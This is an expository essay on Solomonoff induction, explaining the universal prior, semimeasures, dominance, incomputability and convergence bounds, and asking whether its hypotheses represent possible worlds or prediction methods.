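# What the hypotheses in Solomonoff induction stand for: possible worlds or prediction methods

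## Predicting a sequence with all programs at once

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of predicting the next item in a sequence from the items before it. It starts with every computer program that could have printed the sequence so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It drops a program as soon as the program gets an item wrong, and predicts from those that remain. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), one of the three founders of algorithmic information theory, presented the idea as one of four models of induction in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). That paper contains few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970.

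Opinions on the worth of Solomonoff induction differ widely, even between works that use essentially the same formula. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, think one can argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that there can be no universal prediction method and that the theory offers little guidance to people who build real ones.

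### The task and the machine

Bits arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor must give the probability that it will be 1, using only the earlier bits. A predictor is any exact rule that turns a finite string of 0s and 1s into such a probability. Examples are "always say one half" and "say 90% for whatever the last bit was". Restricting the sequence to bits loses little generality, since text, images and measurements all have binary codes, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that even classification and curve fitting can be treated as sequence prediction.

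The theory uses a monotone Turing machine, which has a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and a work tape for calculations. It moves along the input and output tapes in one direction only. It cannot change a bit it has printed, so more input can lengthen the output but never alter what is already there. A *universal* machine of this kind can imitate all the others. Its input begins with a coded description of some machine T, and it treats the rest of the tape as T's input. The code must show where the description ends so that the universal machine can separate it from T's input. Many universal machines exist, and the theory uses a single fixed one.

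Now fill the input tape with the results of fair coin tosses. Most such tapes yield nothing of interest, but some of them happen to spell out a working program. The *universal prior* M(x) is the probability that the output of the machine begins with the string x. As a formula:

M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p), where the sum runs over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Ten coin flips produce a given ten-bit string with probability 2^-10, or one in 1,024, so a ten-bit program adds that much to the sum. A program is *minimal* for x if it makes the machine print x and would no longer do so without its last bit. Restricting the sum to minimal programs prevents double counting. If p prints x, then so do p followed by 0 and p followed by 1, but the tapes that begin with those longer strings also begin with p, so they are already counted.

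Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same weights in another way, starting from indifference. Suppose each of the 32,768 strings of 15 bits has the same probability. A program that needs only ten bits leaves the last five free, so 32 strings encode it, while only one string encodes a program that needs all 15. The shorter program therefore gets 32 times the probability, although nobody assumed a preference for short programs. The preference still depends on the machine, because the machine's code determines which programs are short.

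### How the forecast comes out

To predict, divide. If the data so far are x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is the string x with a 1 added at the end. Of all the weight on programs that print x, the ratio picks out the share that belongs to programs which go on to print a 1.

Suppose the data are 01010101. One program, ten bits long, alternates 0 and 1 forever. Another, 15 bits long, prints the same eight bits and then only 1s. (These lengths are illustrative, since real ones would depend on the machine.) Both programs fit the data but disagree about the ninth bit. The first has weight 1/1,024 and the second 1/32,768, so the shorter program has 32 times the weight. If these were the only programs, the predicted probability of a 0 would be 32/33, about 97%, and that of a 1 would be 1/33, about 3%.

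The ninth bit turns out to be 1. The ten-bit program had 32 times the weight of the 15-bit program, but it does not print 010101011, so it drops out of the sum. The 15-bit program keeps its weight of 1/32,768 and is now the only one left, so the forecast for the tenth bit is 1 with certainty. This is ordinary Bayesian updating in the special case where each hypothesis either fits the data perfectly or fails outright. The remaining programs keep their original weights, and their shares of the total rise because others have dropped out.

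The forecast is certain after nine bits only because we have considered just two programs. A third program could begin with six bits that tell the machine to copy the rest of the input tape to the output. Since that tape holds coin tosses, this copier amounts to the hypothesis that the data are coin tosses too, so the theory can include random processes even though its machine is deterministic. The copier prints 01010101 only if those eight bits follow its own six on the tape, so the minimal program has 14 bits and weight 1/16,384, twice the weight of the 15-bit program. With all three programs, the forecast for 0 as the ninth bit is 33/35, about 94%. If the ninth bit is 1 instead, the copier needs 15 bits to match the data, which gives it the same weight as the 15-bit program, and the forecast for another 1 is 75%. The copier's weight halves with every bit of data, whereas a program that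 fixes the whole sequence in advance keeps its weight until a bit contradicts it.

### The basic concepts

A *measure* μ gives every finite binary string x a probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every x. The simplest example is the fair coin, which gives each string of n bits probability 2^-n.

A *semimeasure* satisfies a weaker condition, under which the probabilities of a string's two extensions may add up to less than the probability of the string itself, and the empty string may have a probability below 1. Consider a machine that prints 01 on any input and then runs forever without printing anything more. It gives 01 probability 1, but gives 010 and 011 probability 0. The missing probability is the *semimeasure loss*. M has this loss on every string because, as Hutter explains in *On Generalized Computable Universal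 Priors and their Convergence*, for any x there are programs that print x and nothing after it. Strictly speaking, the forecasts for 0 and 1 therefore add up to slightly less than 1. (The figures above ignore this, since none of the three programs ever stops printing.) Solomonoff rescaled the two forecasts at each step so that they add up to 1. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that the rescaled version keeps the ratio between the two forecasts and predicts just as well.

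A function is *lower semicomputable* if some program can produce estimates that never decrease and converge to its value from below, without indicating how close they are. M is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and add 2^-ℓ(p) to a total whenever another minimal program p has finished printing x. If the total is 0.02 after a day, M(x) is at least 0.02, but it could still be 0.3 if some short program is very slow.

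A *mixture* is a weighted sum of measures or semimeasures. For example, a mixture can put weight ½ on the fair coin and ½ on the measure that gives probability 1 to the sequence of all 0s. It gives the string 000 probability ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 1 = 9/16, and the probability of another 0 after that string is 17/18. M is also a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, as Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) show in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*.

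*Dominance* is the property that a mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one of its components gives it. The mixture of the coin and the all-0s measure gives every string at least half the probability that the coin gives it. For M, the fraction depends on the length of the component's description. If the description of a machine T takes 20 bits, M(x) is at least 2^-20 (about a millionth) of the probability that T prints x on random input. This is because x appears whenever the first 20 coin tosses spell out T and the remaining tosses lead T to print x. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the result more generally, for any string at the start of the input tape. The fraction stays the same however long the data grow, and most of the theory's guarantees come from that.

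The *complexity* K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on the chosen universal machine. A string of a million alternating bits has low complexity, because a short program can alternate bits and stop after a million. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Semimeasures also have a complexity, and Hutter uses it to state the dominance of M: M(x) is at least 2^-K(ρ) times ρ(x) for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ρ, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine.

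The choice of machine is a weakness. Changing it alters every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Writers on the subject often treat this bound as settling the matter, but Sterkenburg points out that the difference for a given string can be made as large as one likes by picking the second machine after seeing the string. The same freedom affects the forecasts, since someone could choose a machine on which the 15-bit program of the example takes five bits and the ten-bit program takes 40.

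### Why no computer can calculate M

Dominance limits how often M can be badly wrong. Suppose a 100-bit program prints an infinite sequence. Then M(x) is at least 2^-100 for every beginning x of that sequence. But M(x) is also the product of the probabilities M assigns to the successive bits of x, and each bit assigned a probability of one half or less cuts the product at least in half. So there can be at most 100 such bits in the whole sequence.

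This implies that no program can compute M exactly, as a short proof by Leike and Hutter shows. Suppose such a program existed. It could also compute M's forecasts, and we could use it to build a sequence that always goes against them: write 0 wherever M gives 1 a probability above one half, and write 1 otherwise. M then gives every bit of this sequence a probability of one half or less. But the sequence is itself produced by a program of finite length, so M can give only finitely many of its bits a probability that low, which is a contradiction.

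Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 used a version of it against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a branch of logic. Putnam argued that no computable method can eventually learn every computable pattern. M does eventually learn every such pattern, so it is not computable.

The forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself. The estimates of M(x1) and M(x) only rise, but the estimate of their ratio can rise with the numerator or fall with the denominator. Leike and Hutter prove that the ratio is not lower semicomputable. It is only *limit computable*, which means that some program produces estimates that converge to the right value but may move in either direction along the way. An estimate taken at any point may therefore be too high or too low.

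### Two ways to read a program

The ten-bit program in the example can be interpreted in two ways without changing the arithmetic. It can be a guess that the data come from a mechanism that alternates between 0 and 1. Its weight is then a degree of belief, and the ninth bit proved the guess false. The program can also be a forecasting rule, "expect the opposite of the last bit", one of an enormous number of rules whose forecasts the predictor averages. Its weight is then a measure of trust, and the ninth bit showed that the rule had failed on this sequence, whatever the sequence's source.

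Each program can be read as a candidate for what produces the data (the *world reading*) or as a way of forecasting them (the *method reading*). The world reading is more familiar. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* begins with the assumption that our world is computed, and treats a program's output as the history of a universe. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the aim of universal induction as finding the true process behind our entire reality, which requires considering "all possible worlds in a certain sense". But they add that a hypothesis need not come with any meaningful mechanism, since a probability distribution over observations is enough, and this leaves room for the method reading. Sterkenburg goes at least partway toward that reading. He observes that a class of measures corresponds to a pool of predictors, and that the mixture can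 be rewritten as a rule for combining their forecasts. His 2018 doctoral thesis has separate sections on mixtures over measures and mixtures over prediction methods.

Whether the hypotheses stand for possible worlds or prediction methods might matter once the environment contains agents. If they stand for worlds, some describe worlds whose inhabitants can reason about the predictor and may want to influence its forecasts. A predictor that also acts would have to locate itself among the things it predicts. If the hypotheses are prediction methods, a program has a track record but no inhabitants, and it is less clear what either concern would mean.

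## Why the formula does not settle the question

The way M is built does not settle what the hypotheses are, because M has several definitions that give every string the same probability but add up quite different things. If we looked only at the definition that sums over programs, the programs would seem to be the hypotheses, and we would only have to ask what a program stands for.

### Three ways to define a universal prior

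Solomonoff's construction gives the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input is a sequence of coin tosses. The definition includes a machine and its inputs, but no list of hypotheses and their probabilities.

Levin's construction begins with such a list. Take all the lower semicomputable semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, and give each a positive weight, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The *universal mixture* is

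ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the whole list.

The weights wᵢ must themselves be lower semicomputable. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) uses a common choice, 2^-K(ν), which gives more weight to semimeasures with shorter descriptions. These weights look like an ordinary Bayesian prior over hypotheses.

The last definition specifies only a property. A lower semicomputable semimeasure is *universally dominant* if it dominates every other one, as M does. Levin's 1971 doctoral thesis, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), proves that such a semimeasure exists. It adds that no computable measure dominates all computable measures.

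Sterkenburg (2018) notes in *Universal Prediction* that this last claim also follows from Putnam's argument, since a measure that dominated all the computable ones would learn every computable pattern. The theory therefore uses semimeasures, even though some of them describe sources that may stop mid-sequence.

Mathematicians had long known that Solomonoff's and Levin's constructions agree up to a constant factor. Their predictions could still differ, since doubling M(x1) while leaving M(x) unchanged turns a forecast of 40% into one of 80%. Wood and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's priors and Levin's universal mixtures are exactly the same class of functions, except at the empty string, which has probability 1 in Solomonoff's construction and less than 1 in Levin's. The class of universally dominant semimeasures is strictly larger than this shared class.

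### From a machine to a mixture and back

Getting from a machine to a mixture only takes some regrouping. Every input that makes the universal machine print anything begins with the code of some machine Tᵢ, so we can sort the inputs by that code. Write λᵢ(x) for the probability that Tᵢ, fed coin tosses, prints a string beginning with x, and cᵢ for the length of its code. A random tape begins with that code with probability 2^-cᵢ, so

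M(x) = Σ 2^-cᵢ λᵢ(x), where the sum runs over all machines Tᵢ.

No code is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Each λᵢ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and each lower semicomputable semimeasure is the λᵢ of some machine (again leaving aside the empty string). The sum is therefore a universal mixture.

In the other direction, we start with the weights and have to build a machine. Suppose ν₅ has weight 5/8. We reserve two codes for it, 0 and 100. Whenever the tape begins with either code, the new machine imitates a machine that generates ν₅. This happens with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. In general, we know the weights only through estimates that keep rising, so the construction reserves more codes each time an estimate goes up. A standard result about codes guarantees that suitable codes never run out as long as the weights add up to at most 1.

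Sterkenburg noticed a gap in this half of the proof. The new machine has to be universal, but a list of machines can generate every semimeasure without containing every machine. The list does include a machine that generates the same semimeasure as some universal machine, so he replaces that machine with the universal one. This changes no probabilities, and it lets the new machine imitate all the others.

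A universally dominant semimeasure need not be a universal mixture, meaning one that gives positive weight to every hypothesis. Every universal mixture loses some probability after every string, as M does. Wood and colleagues show that after a string x of n bits, the share of M(x) lost is at least a fixed multiple of 2^-K(n), because any program that prints x can be wrapped in another that halts it after n bits. They then take a dominant semimeasure, halve its value on all strings of two or more bits, and set the probabilities of 0 and 1 to one half each. The result is still universally dominant, but it loses nothing at the first bit, so it cannot be a universal mixture. The proofs of convergence to the true source require only dominance, so a predictor can have that guarantee without being a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues leave open whether universal mixtures have any advantage over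 other dominant semimeasures.

### One prior, many lists of hypotheses

Even when a prior is a mixture, it can be divided into hypotheses in many ways. We can count the six-bit copier from the earlier example as one random hypothesis, "the data are coin tosses", with weight 1/64. It gives the string 01010101 probability 1/256, so it contributes 1/16,384 to M. Or we can count 256 deterministic programs of 14 bits, each consisting of the copier followed by eight particular bits to print. Each has weight 1/16,384, and exactly one prints 01010101, so the contribution to M is the same. But on the first count the data make one hypothesis less probable, while on the second they rule out 255 hypotheses and leave the weight of the remaining one unchanged.

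*Universal Learning Theory* explains why this works in general: probabilistic semimeasures are weighted averages of deterministic ones, so adding the probabilistic ones to a mixture gains nothing. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, conclude that acting on beliefs about deterministic programs is identical to acting on beliefs about a much larger set of environments with randomness. In the coin case, however, a 14-bit copier determines only eight bits of data and must read more tape to print a ninth. To determine an infinite sequence it needs an infinite tape, and almost all infinite tapes contain sequences that no finite program could generate.

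An example with three machines shows what happens to the weights. Let ν₀ be the source that prints only 0s and ν₁ the fair coin. A third machine first reads one bit from its tape, then behaves like the first source if the bit is 0 and like the second if it is 1. The semimeasure it generates is ν = ½ν₀ + ½ν₁. Now compare a prior that gives each of the three a weight of one third with a prior that gives one half each to ν₀ and ν₁. The first comes to

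⅓ν + ⅓ν₀ + ⅓ν₁ = (1/6 + 1/3)ν₀ + (1/6 + 1/3)ν₁ = ½ν₀ + ½ν₁,

which is the second. We could also put all the weight on ν. The table shows the three priors after the data 000.

| Prior weights | Weight of ν after 000 | Weight of ν₀ after 000 | Weight of ν₁ after 000 | Forecast for another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each on ν, ν₀ and ν₁ | 1/3 | 16/27 | 2/27 | 17/18 |
| One half each on ν₀ and ν₁ | none | 8/9 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
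| Everything on ν | 1 | none | none | 17/18 |

The forecasts agree here and after any other data, but the probability that the source prints only 0s is 59% on the first line and 89% on the second. The third line has no such hypothesis. All its weight stays on ν whatever happens, and the learning takes place inside ν, whose forecasts shift towards 0. If the hypotheses are read as worlds, the second line expresses uncertainty about which of two worlds is ours, while the third describes a single world that begins with a coin toss. If they are read as methods, the second line pools two prediction methods, while the third is a single method that already averages them.

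M is in the same position on a much larger scale. Its list of machines includes other universal machines, each of which generates a component that is itself a mixture of all the components. We can spread such a component's weight over the rest without changing M, so M does not fix a unique weight for each hypothesis. Sterkenburg shows how much freedom this leaves. For any standard listing of the semimeasures, a given M has a set of weights that are computable and add up to exactly 1. He constructs them by giving each semimeasure a small computable weight and putting the remainder of M into one specially built semimeasure. Any spare weight goes to a semimeasure that assigns probability 0 to every string and so never affects a forecast. The same M also has a set of weights that dominates all other lower semicomputable weights, in the way that M dominates other semimeasures.

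The choice of weights can also reflect different ideas of simplicity. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights a semimeasure by the probability that random code generates it, which counts all of its codes and not only the shortest. A semimeasure with a long description can therefore still get a large weight if many programs generate it. The post argues that these weights differ from the usual 2^-K(ν) by more than a constant factor, although the two resulting mixtures differ by no more than a constant factor.

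### The comparison with de Finetti's theorem

Philosophers of probability have faced a similar situation. A probability assignment is *exchangeable* if the probability of a string depends only on how many 0s and 1s it contains, not on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that every exchangeable assignment is a mixture of assignments, each describing independent tosses of a coin with a particular bias.

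One prediction rule forecasts a 1 with probability (n + 1)/(t + 2) after t bits, n of which were 1s. It gives 110 the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and it gives 101 and 011 the same probability. If the bits instead come from a coin whose unknown probability θ of giving a 1 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of 110 is the average of θ²(1 − θ), which is also 1/12. The rule makes exactly the same forecasts as this coin model, even though its definition does not involve a coin.

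De Finetti disliked talk of events with a "fixed but unknown probability", and his theorem allowed him to replace it with a symmetry in a person's own judgments. But one can also read the theorem as showing that anyone whose forecasts are exchangeable is in effect assuming that the data come from a coin of unknown bias.

Sterkenburg calls the result of Wood and colleagues a representation theorem because he thinks it can play the same role as de Finetti's. Solomonoff's construction is usually presented in terms of short programs and data compression, and Sterkenburg takes the theorem to show that a predictor built this way assumes the data come from a lower semicomputable source. (He later narrows this to computable measures, since he finds it unclear what it would mean for data to come from a semimeasure.) Someone with de Finetti's distaste for unknown sources could instead use the same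 equation to drop them and keep only the machine and its random input.

He concedes that the analogy is limited. De Finetti's coins are the extreme points of the exchangeable assignments, meaning that none is a mixture of other exchangeable assignments. Nothing comparable seems to hold for M. There is only one class of semimeasures here, and M belongs to the class it mixes. There is also no result that M breaks down uniquely into members of some narrower class. He calls one direction of the proof a trivial rewriting, and the other is not very hard.

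In de Finetti's case, the forecasts determine the hypotheses, because we can work out from an exchangeable assignment which biased coins it mixes and in what proportions. The three machines show that we cannot do the same with M. The theorem therefore gives some support to the claim that Solomonoff's predictor assumes something about where data come from, but much less to any particular account of what that assumption is about.

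### Choosing a machine is choosing the weights

The two halves of the proof also show that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights of a mixture. A machine's codes fix the weights, and any permitted weights can be turned into codes for some machine. Other writers had noticed this connection, but Sterkenburg points out that the theorem makes it exact.

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the problem with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Suppose the first bit of a code separates vegetables from fruit and a second bit separates the two fruits. If we treat the two values of each bit as equally likely, the carrot has probability 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. If we instead give each object its own letter and treat the three letters as equally likely, each object has probability 1/3. The results differ because we applied indifference to bit values in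 the first code and to letters in the second. With a universal machine, dominance limits how much such a choice matters, but we still have to make one.

The definition of M does not even require fair coin tosses. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that we can replace them with almost any computable source of random bits, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability, and still obtain the same class of priors. If a coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 35%, while an equally long program of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion. Some other universal machine compensates for this difference and yields the same M. Sterkenburg thinks this undermines the idea that M rests on indifference between inputs of equal length, since the fair coin is only an incidental feature of one way of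 writing M down.

The choice of universal prior can have a lasting effect on the probabilities assigned to sequences, and sometimes on forecasts of the next bit. Suppose one universal prior puts weight 0.9 on one computable sequence, and another puts 0.9 on a different one. The first prior gives every beginning of the first sequence a probability of at least 0.9, while the second eventually gives them at most 0.1. This gap never closes, though both priors come to forecast the sequence's next bit almost perfectly. Sterkenburg proves that forecasts can also keep differing: for every universal machine there is a second one and a sequence on which their forecasts never converge. Carnap's rules of induction, which include the (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule, also have adjustable parameters, but their forecasts all approach the observed frequency, so the effect of the initial choice fades.

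Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice of machine. By 2009 he had come to accept the choice as a way of putting prior information into the method. In 2010 Müller tried to find an objective choice by letting universal machines imitate one another at random and asking how often each would turn up in the long run. No stable long-run distribution exists, and Müller concluded that the dependence could not be removed completely. Solomonoff's later view seems hard to avoid, since the machine and the weights are interchangeable.

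### Doing without hypotheses

M can also be taken as a single assignment of belief to sequences, with no components. Sterkenburg sets out this option before he introduces any mixtures. Any forecasting rule determines the probability of a whole string, because we can multiply the forecasts it makes along the way, as we did for 110. Conversely, any assignment of probabilities to strings determines forecasts by division. (Division fails if a string has probability zero, but M gives every string a positive probability.) By Bayes's rule, after seeing x you should then believe what you previously believed conditional on x, and you can do this without asking which hypothesis produced x.

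Solomonoff described the project in similar terms in 1964. He wrote that a complete theory of induction is possible if we can assign a prior probability to every conceivable sequence of symbols. Levin defended M similarly in 1970. He argued that if we know nothing in advance about a sequence, the weakest claim we can make about it is that it is a random draw from M, and that this is what people mean by an a priori probability.

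This option is consistent, but it does not easily explain why anyone should start with M. The (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule is simple enough to assess directly. Sterkenburg observes that M's forecasts seem to have no such natural definition except as the ratio of two of M's values, and those values come from a machine or a mixture. Someone who rejects hypotheses can still appeal to dominance, but dominance is a comparison with all the other semimeasures, so they still need the list as a standard of comparison, even if they believe nothing on it.

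Sunehag and Hutter describe an agent that must choose a program as its guess and then suffers some loss. If the loss depends only on whether the predicted bits are right, they write, the program is "only a representation of that prediction and not really a hypothesis". The task becomes finding an explanation when the loss also depends on exactly which program the agent chose. The agent can use the same beliefs for either task, so the difference lies in what we want from the program.

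Two people who adopt the same M will make the same forecasts on every sequence, even if one thinks M lists the ways the world could be and the other thinks it lists nothing. No data will ever give either of them an advantage. Any reason for calling the components worlds or methods must come from something other than M's probabilities, such as a belief about where data come from or a view of what predictions are for.

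## Hypotheses as possible worlds

The world reading assumes that some process produces the data and that a computer program could describe that process. An early version of this idea came up at the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop on artificial intelligence. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought that every mathematical problem came down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff suggested that predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning was an exception. McCarthy replied that if you came across a machine that had printed the beginning and was still printing, you would take what it printed next as a good guess.

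McCarthy's answer leaves open why we should trust the machine. We might suspect that it is the source of the sequence, or works the same way as the source. We might also trust it only because it has been right so far, which is closer to the method reading. Solomonoff's later writing is closer to the source reading. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) supposes that the data come from a device μ that follows describable rules, possibly with some randomness, and calls μ "the creator of the observed sequence".

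### The classical Bayesian model

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) puts this picture into the standard form of Bayesian statistics. Exactly one hypothesis on a list is true. Each hypothesis ν has a prior weight w(ν), our degree of belief in it before seeing any data, and gives each string x a probability ν(x). The joint probability that ν is true and that the data begin with x is w(ν)ν(x). Summing this over the list gives ξ(x), our prior belief in x. Dividing the joint probability by ξ(x) gives the *posterior* weight of ν, our degree of belief in it after seeing x.

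The earlier prior puts one half on a source of 0s and one half on a fair coin. After the data 000, the source of 0s has a posterior weight of 8/9. On the world reading, we should then be about 89% sure that we are facing a source that will never print a 1. It is as if someone had tossed a coin to choose the source and then let it run, though nobody has to believe that this happened.

In this model Hutter treats "environment", "hypothesis" and "model" as synonyms. He also gives a deterministic version, which assumes that a computable deterministic process governs our world and that l bits are enough to describe it. If we count l-bit programs as we earlier counted 15-bit strings, the share of them that print x approaches M(x) as l grows. But now each program is an environment with a fixed history. If a coin lands heads in such a world, the program had already determined that outcome, so our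 uncertainty about the toss is uncertainty about which program is running.

It is less obvious which worlds belong on the list. Sterkenburg points out that if we only want forecasts that are reliable for every computable source, we could mix all the computable measures and leave out the other semimeasures. Hutter keeps the longer list for a technical reason. No program can list exactly the computable measures, so nobody can even approximate their mixture from below. Adding the other semimeasures, as Levin did, gives a mixture that can be approximated this way. On the world reading, M therefore contains some entries included for mathematical reasons, and few people would call them worlds.

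### Deriving the beliefs from behaviour

Sunehag and Hutter derive Solomonoff induction from four demands on an agent's behaviour. In their setup, a hidden program running on a chosen universal machine generates the data. The agent must pick its own program, and its reward depends on both programs.

The *computability* principle says that the agent's guess must be a program. This settles what the alternatives are.

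The *rationality* principle is about bets. A bet specifies a gain or loss for each program that might be the hidden one. If the agent is willing to accept two bets, it must also be willing to accept their sum and any positive multiple of either. It must be willing to accept a bet that cannot lose, and it must not turn down a guaranteed gain. Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent with these habits acts as if it had attached a weight to each program. It accepts every bet whose weighted total is positive and refuses every bet whose weighted total is negative. The proof treats the acceptable bets and their opposites as two regions of a space and finds a flat surface that separates them. The slope of that surface gives the weights. (This version assumes that the stakes shrink towards zero along the list of programs.)

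The ten-bit and 15-bit programs from the first example have weights in the ratio 32 to 1 after the data 01010101. The agent should accept a bet in which it wins 1 if the ten-bit program is the hidden one and loses 20 if the 15-bit program is, since 32 − 20 is positive. If the possible loss rises to 40, it should refuse.

Rationality alone allows any weights. *Indifference* fixes them by requiring the agent's initial choice between programs to depend only on their lengths and the rewards. If the two values of each bit of code are equally likely, a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^-ℓ. *Time consistency* then requires the agent to keep its choice when a new bit agrees with that choice and the rewards have not changed. The relative weights of the surviving continuations therefore stay the same, and the agent updates by Bayes's rule.

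Sunehag and Hutter argue that the derivation needs all of these principles. Without rationality, for instance, the agent could choose the same short program every time, and without time consistency it could later change its mind about its original beliefs. But the setup already assumes that a program on the chosen machine generates the data, which is the most contested assumption. The derivation shows how someone who believes this should reason, without giving any reason to believe it.

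### How quickly the forecasts become accurate

The main argument for trusting these beliefs is a convergence theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose the data come from a computable measure μ. Let m be the probability that μ gives to a 1 as the next bit, and let q be the forecast of the universal mixture ξ whose weights are 2^-K(ν). Both depend on the bits so far. Then

Σ E[(q − m)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

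where the sum runs over all bits, forever, and E is the average over the data that μ might produce.

The proof starts with dominance. For every string x, ξ(x) is at least 2^-K(μ) times μ(x), so the natural logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most K(μ) ln 2, however long x is. The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts made along the way, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. Each term compares the probability that μ gave to the bit that occurred with the probability that ξ gave to it. Averaged over what μ might produce next, the term is the *relative entropy* between the two forecasts:

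m ln(m/q) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − q)).

By a standard inequality, this relative entropy is at least 2(q − m)². For example, with m = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the relative entropy is about 0.0204 and twice the squared error is 0.02. If ξ's forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, the term is larger, so the bound still holds. Twice the expected total of squared errors is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, and halving both sides gives the theorem.

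If K(μ) is 100, the total is at most 100 × 0.3466, or about 34.7. An error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so we should expect at most about 3,470 such errors over all time. The limit is about 139 for errors larger than 0.5 and about 347,000 for errors larger than 0.01. Since the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1.

These figures are exact for the mixture with weights 2^-K(ν). Hutter notes that the bound holds for M up to an added constant. Solomonoff states the theorem for his rescaled version of M, with a total of about half of K(μ) ln 2.

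A simpler bound holds if the source is deterministic. The probability that ξ gives to the wrong bit is never more than −ln of the probability it gives to the right one. Over the whole sequence, the probabilities given to wrong bits add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, which is about 69.3 for a source of complexity 100.

A bound on the expected total error still allows a small chance that the actual total is much larger. Hutter cites a result that limits this chance, using a slightly different measure of error called the squared Hellinger distance. By this measure, the probability that the total exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by 20 or more is at most e^-10, or about one in 22,000. He also notes that for most sources every predictor must make a number of errors roughly proportional to K(μ), so no other method could improve the bound much.

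The theorem does not restrict when the errors occur. Solomonoff gives an example from a related problem, in which a system that answers questions has a similar guarantee. Suppose the questions are about algebra until the system is nearly always right, and then they switch to linguistics. The errors return, but this does not violate the bound, because K(μ) covers everything the source will ever do, and a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that can answer only the algebra questions.

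Past data can also make the remaining errors much fewer than the total bound suggests. Hutter imagines a source that repeatedly shows the same picture, which has a complexity of about a million bits. The total bound allows about a million errors. But once the picture has appeared, specifying "the same picture again" takes very few extra bits, and he cites a bound on future errors which shows that few remain.

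The theorem is about forecasts, which can be good even if belief never settles on the true world. Compare a fair coin with a source that behaves like a fair coin except that its thousandth bit is always 0. If the thousandth bit is 0, the odds in favour of the unusual source double. Both sources give every later bit an even chance of being 0 or 1, so no further data can change the odds between them.

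### What beliefs about worlds can do

If the hypotheses are possible worlds, we can use their weights to answer questions that we cannot answer from a forecast of the next bit, such as whether a general law is true. Suppose 1 stands for a black raven and 0 for a raven of any other colour. Under the (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule, after n black ravens the probability that the next k are also black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This goes to zero as k grows, so in an infinite population the law that all ravens are black has probability zero, whatever we observe. Even in a population of a million, seeing 10,000 black ravens and no others would make the law only about 1% probable.

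Hutter traces this to the uniform prior over biases, which gives no weight to the hypothesis that every raven is black. If we give that hypothesis a prior of one half and spread the other half evenly over the biases, its probability after n black ravens is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 10,000 black ravens that is 99.99%, even in an infinite population.

M needs no such correction, because some program prints 1s forever, which gives the law positive weight from the start. The probability M gives to a run of n 1s cannot rise as n grows, and dominance keeps it above a fixed positive number, so it converges to some c > 0. After n 1s, the probability that all later bits are also 1s is c divided by the probability M gave to those n 1s. This ratio approaches 1 as n grows.

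After n 1s, M assigns a 0 a probability of about 2^-K(n), up to constant factors. This is small for most n, but it is much larger when n has a short description. If each bit records whether the sun rose, an odd side effect is that M assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a typical day around that time. This makes sense if the hypotheses are worlds, since a world that changes on day 2^20 has a short program. Hutter does not find this completely absurd, and he mentions the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000.

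Scientists also use old evidence to support new theories. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. It is hard to say what prior a Bayesian should give to a theory that nobody had thought of when the evidence came in. Hutter answers that Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory a prior from the start, and that this prior depends only on the theory's complexity. Building the evidence into a theory to make it fit would lengthen the theory's description and so lower its prior. This answer applies to an ideal reasoner, since people cannot consider every computable theory.

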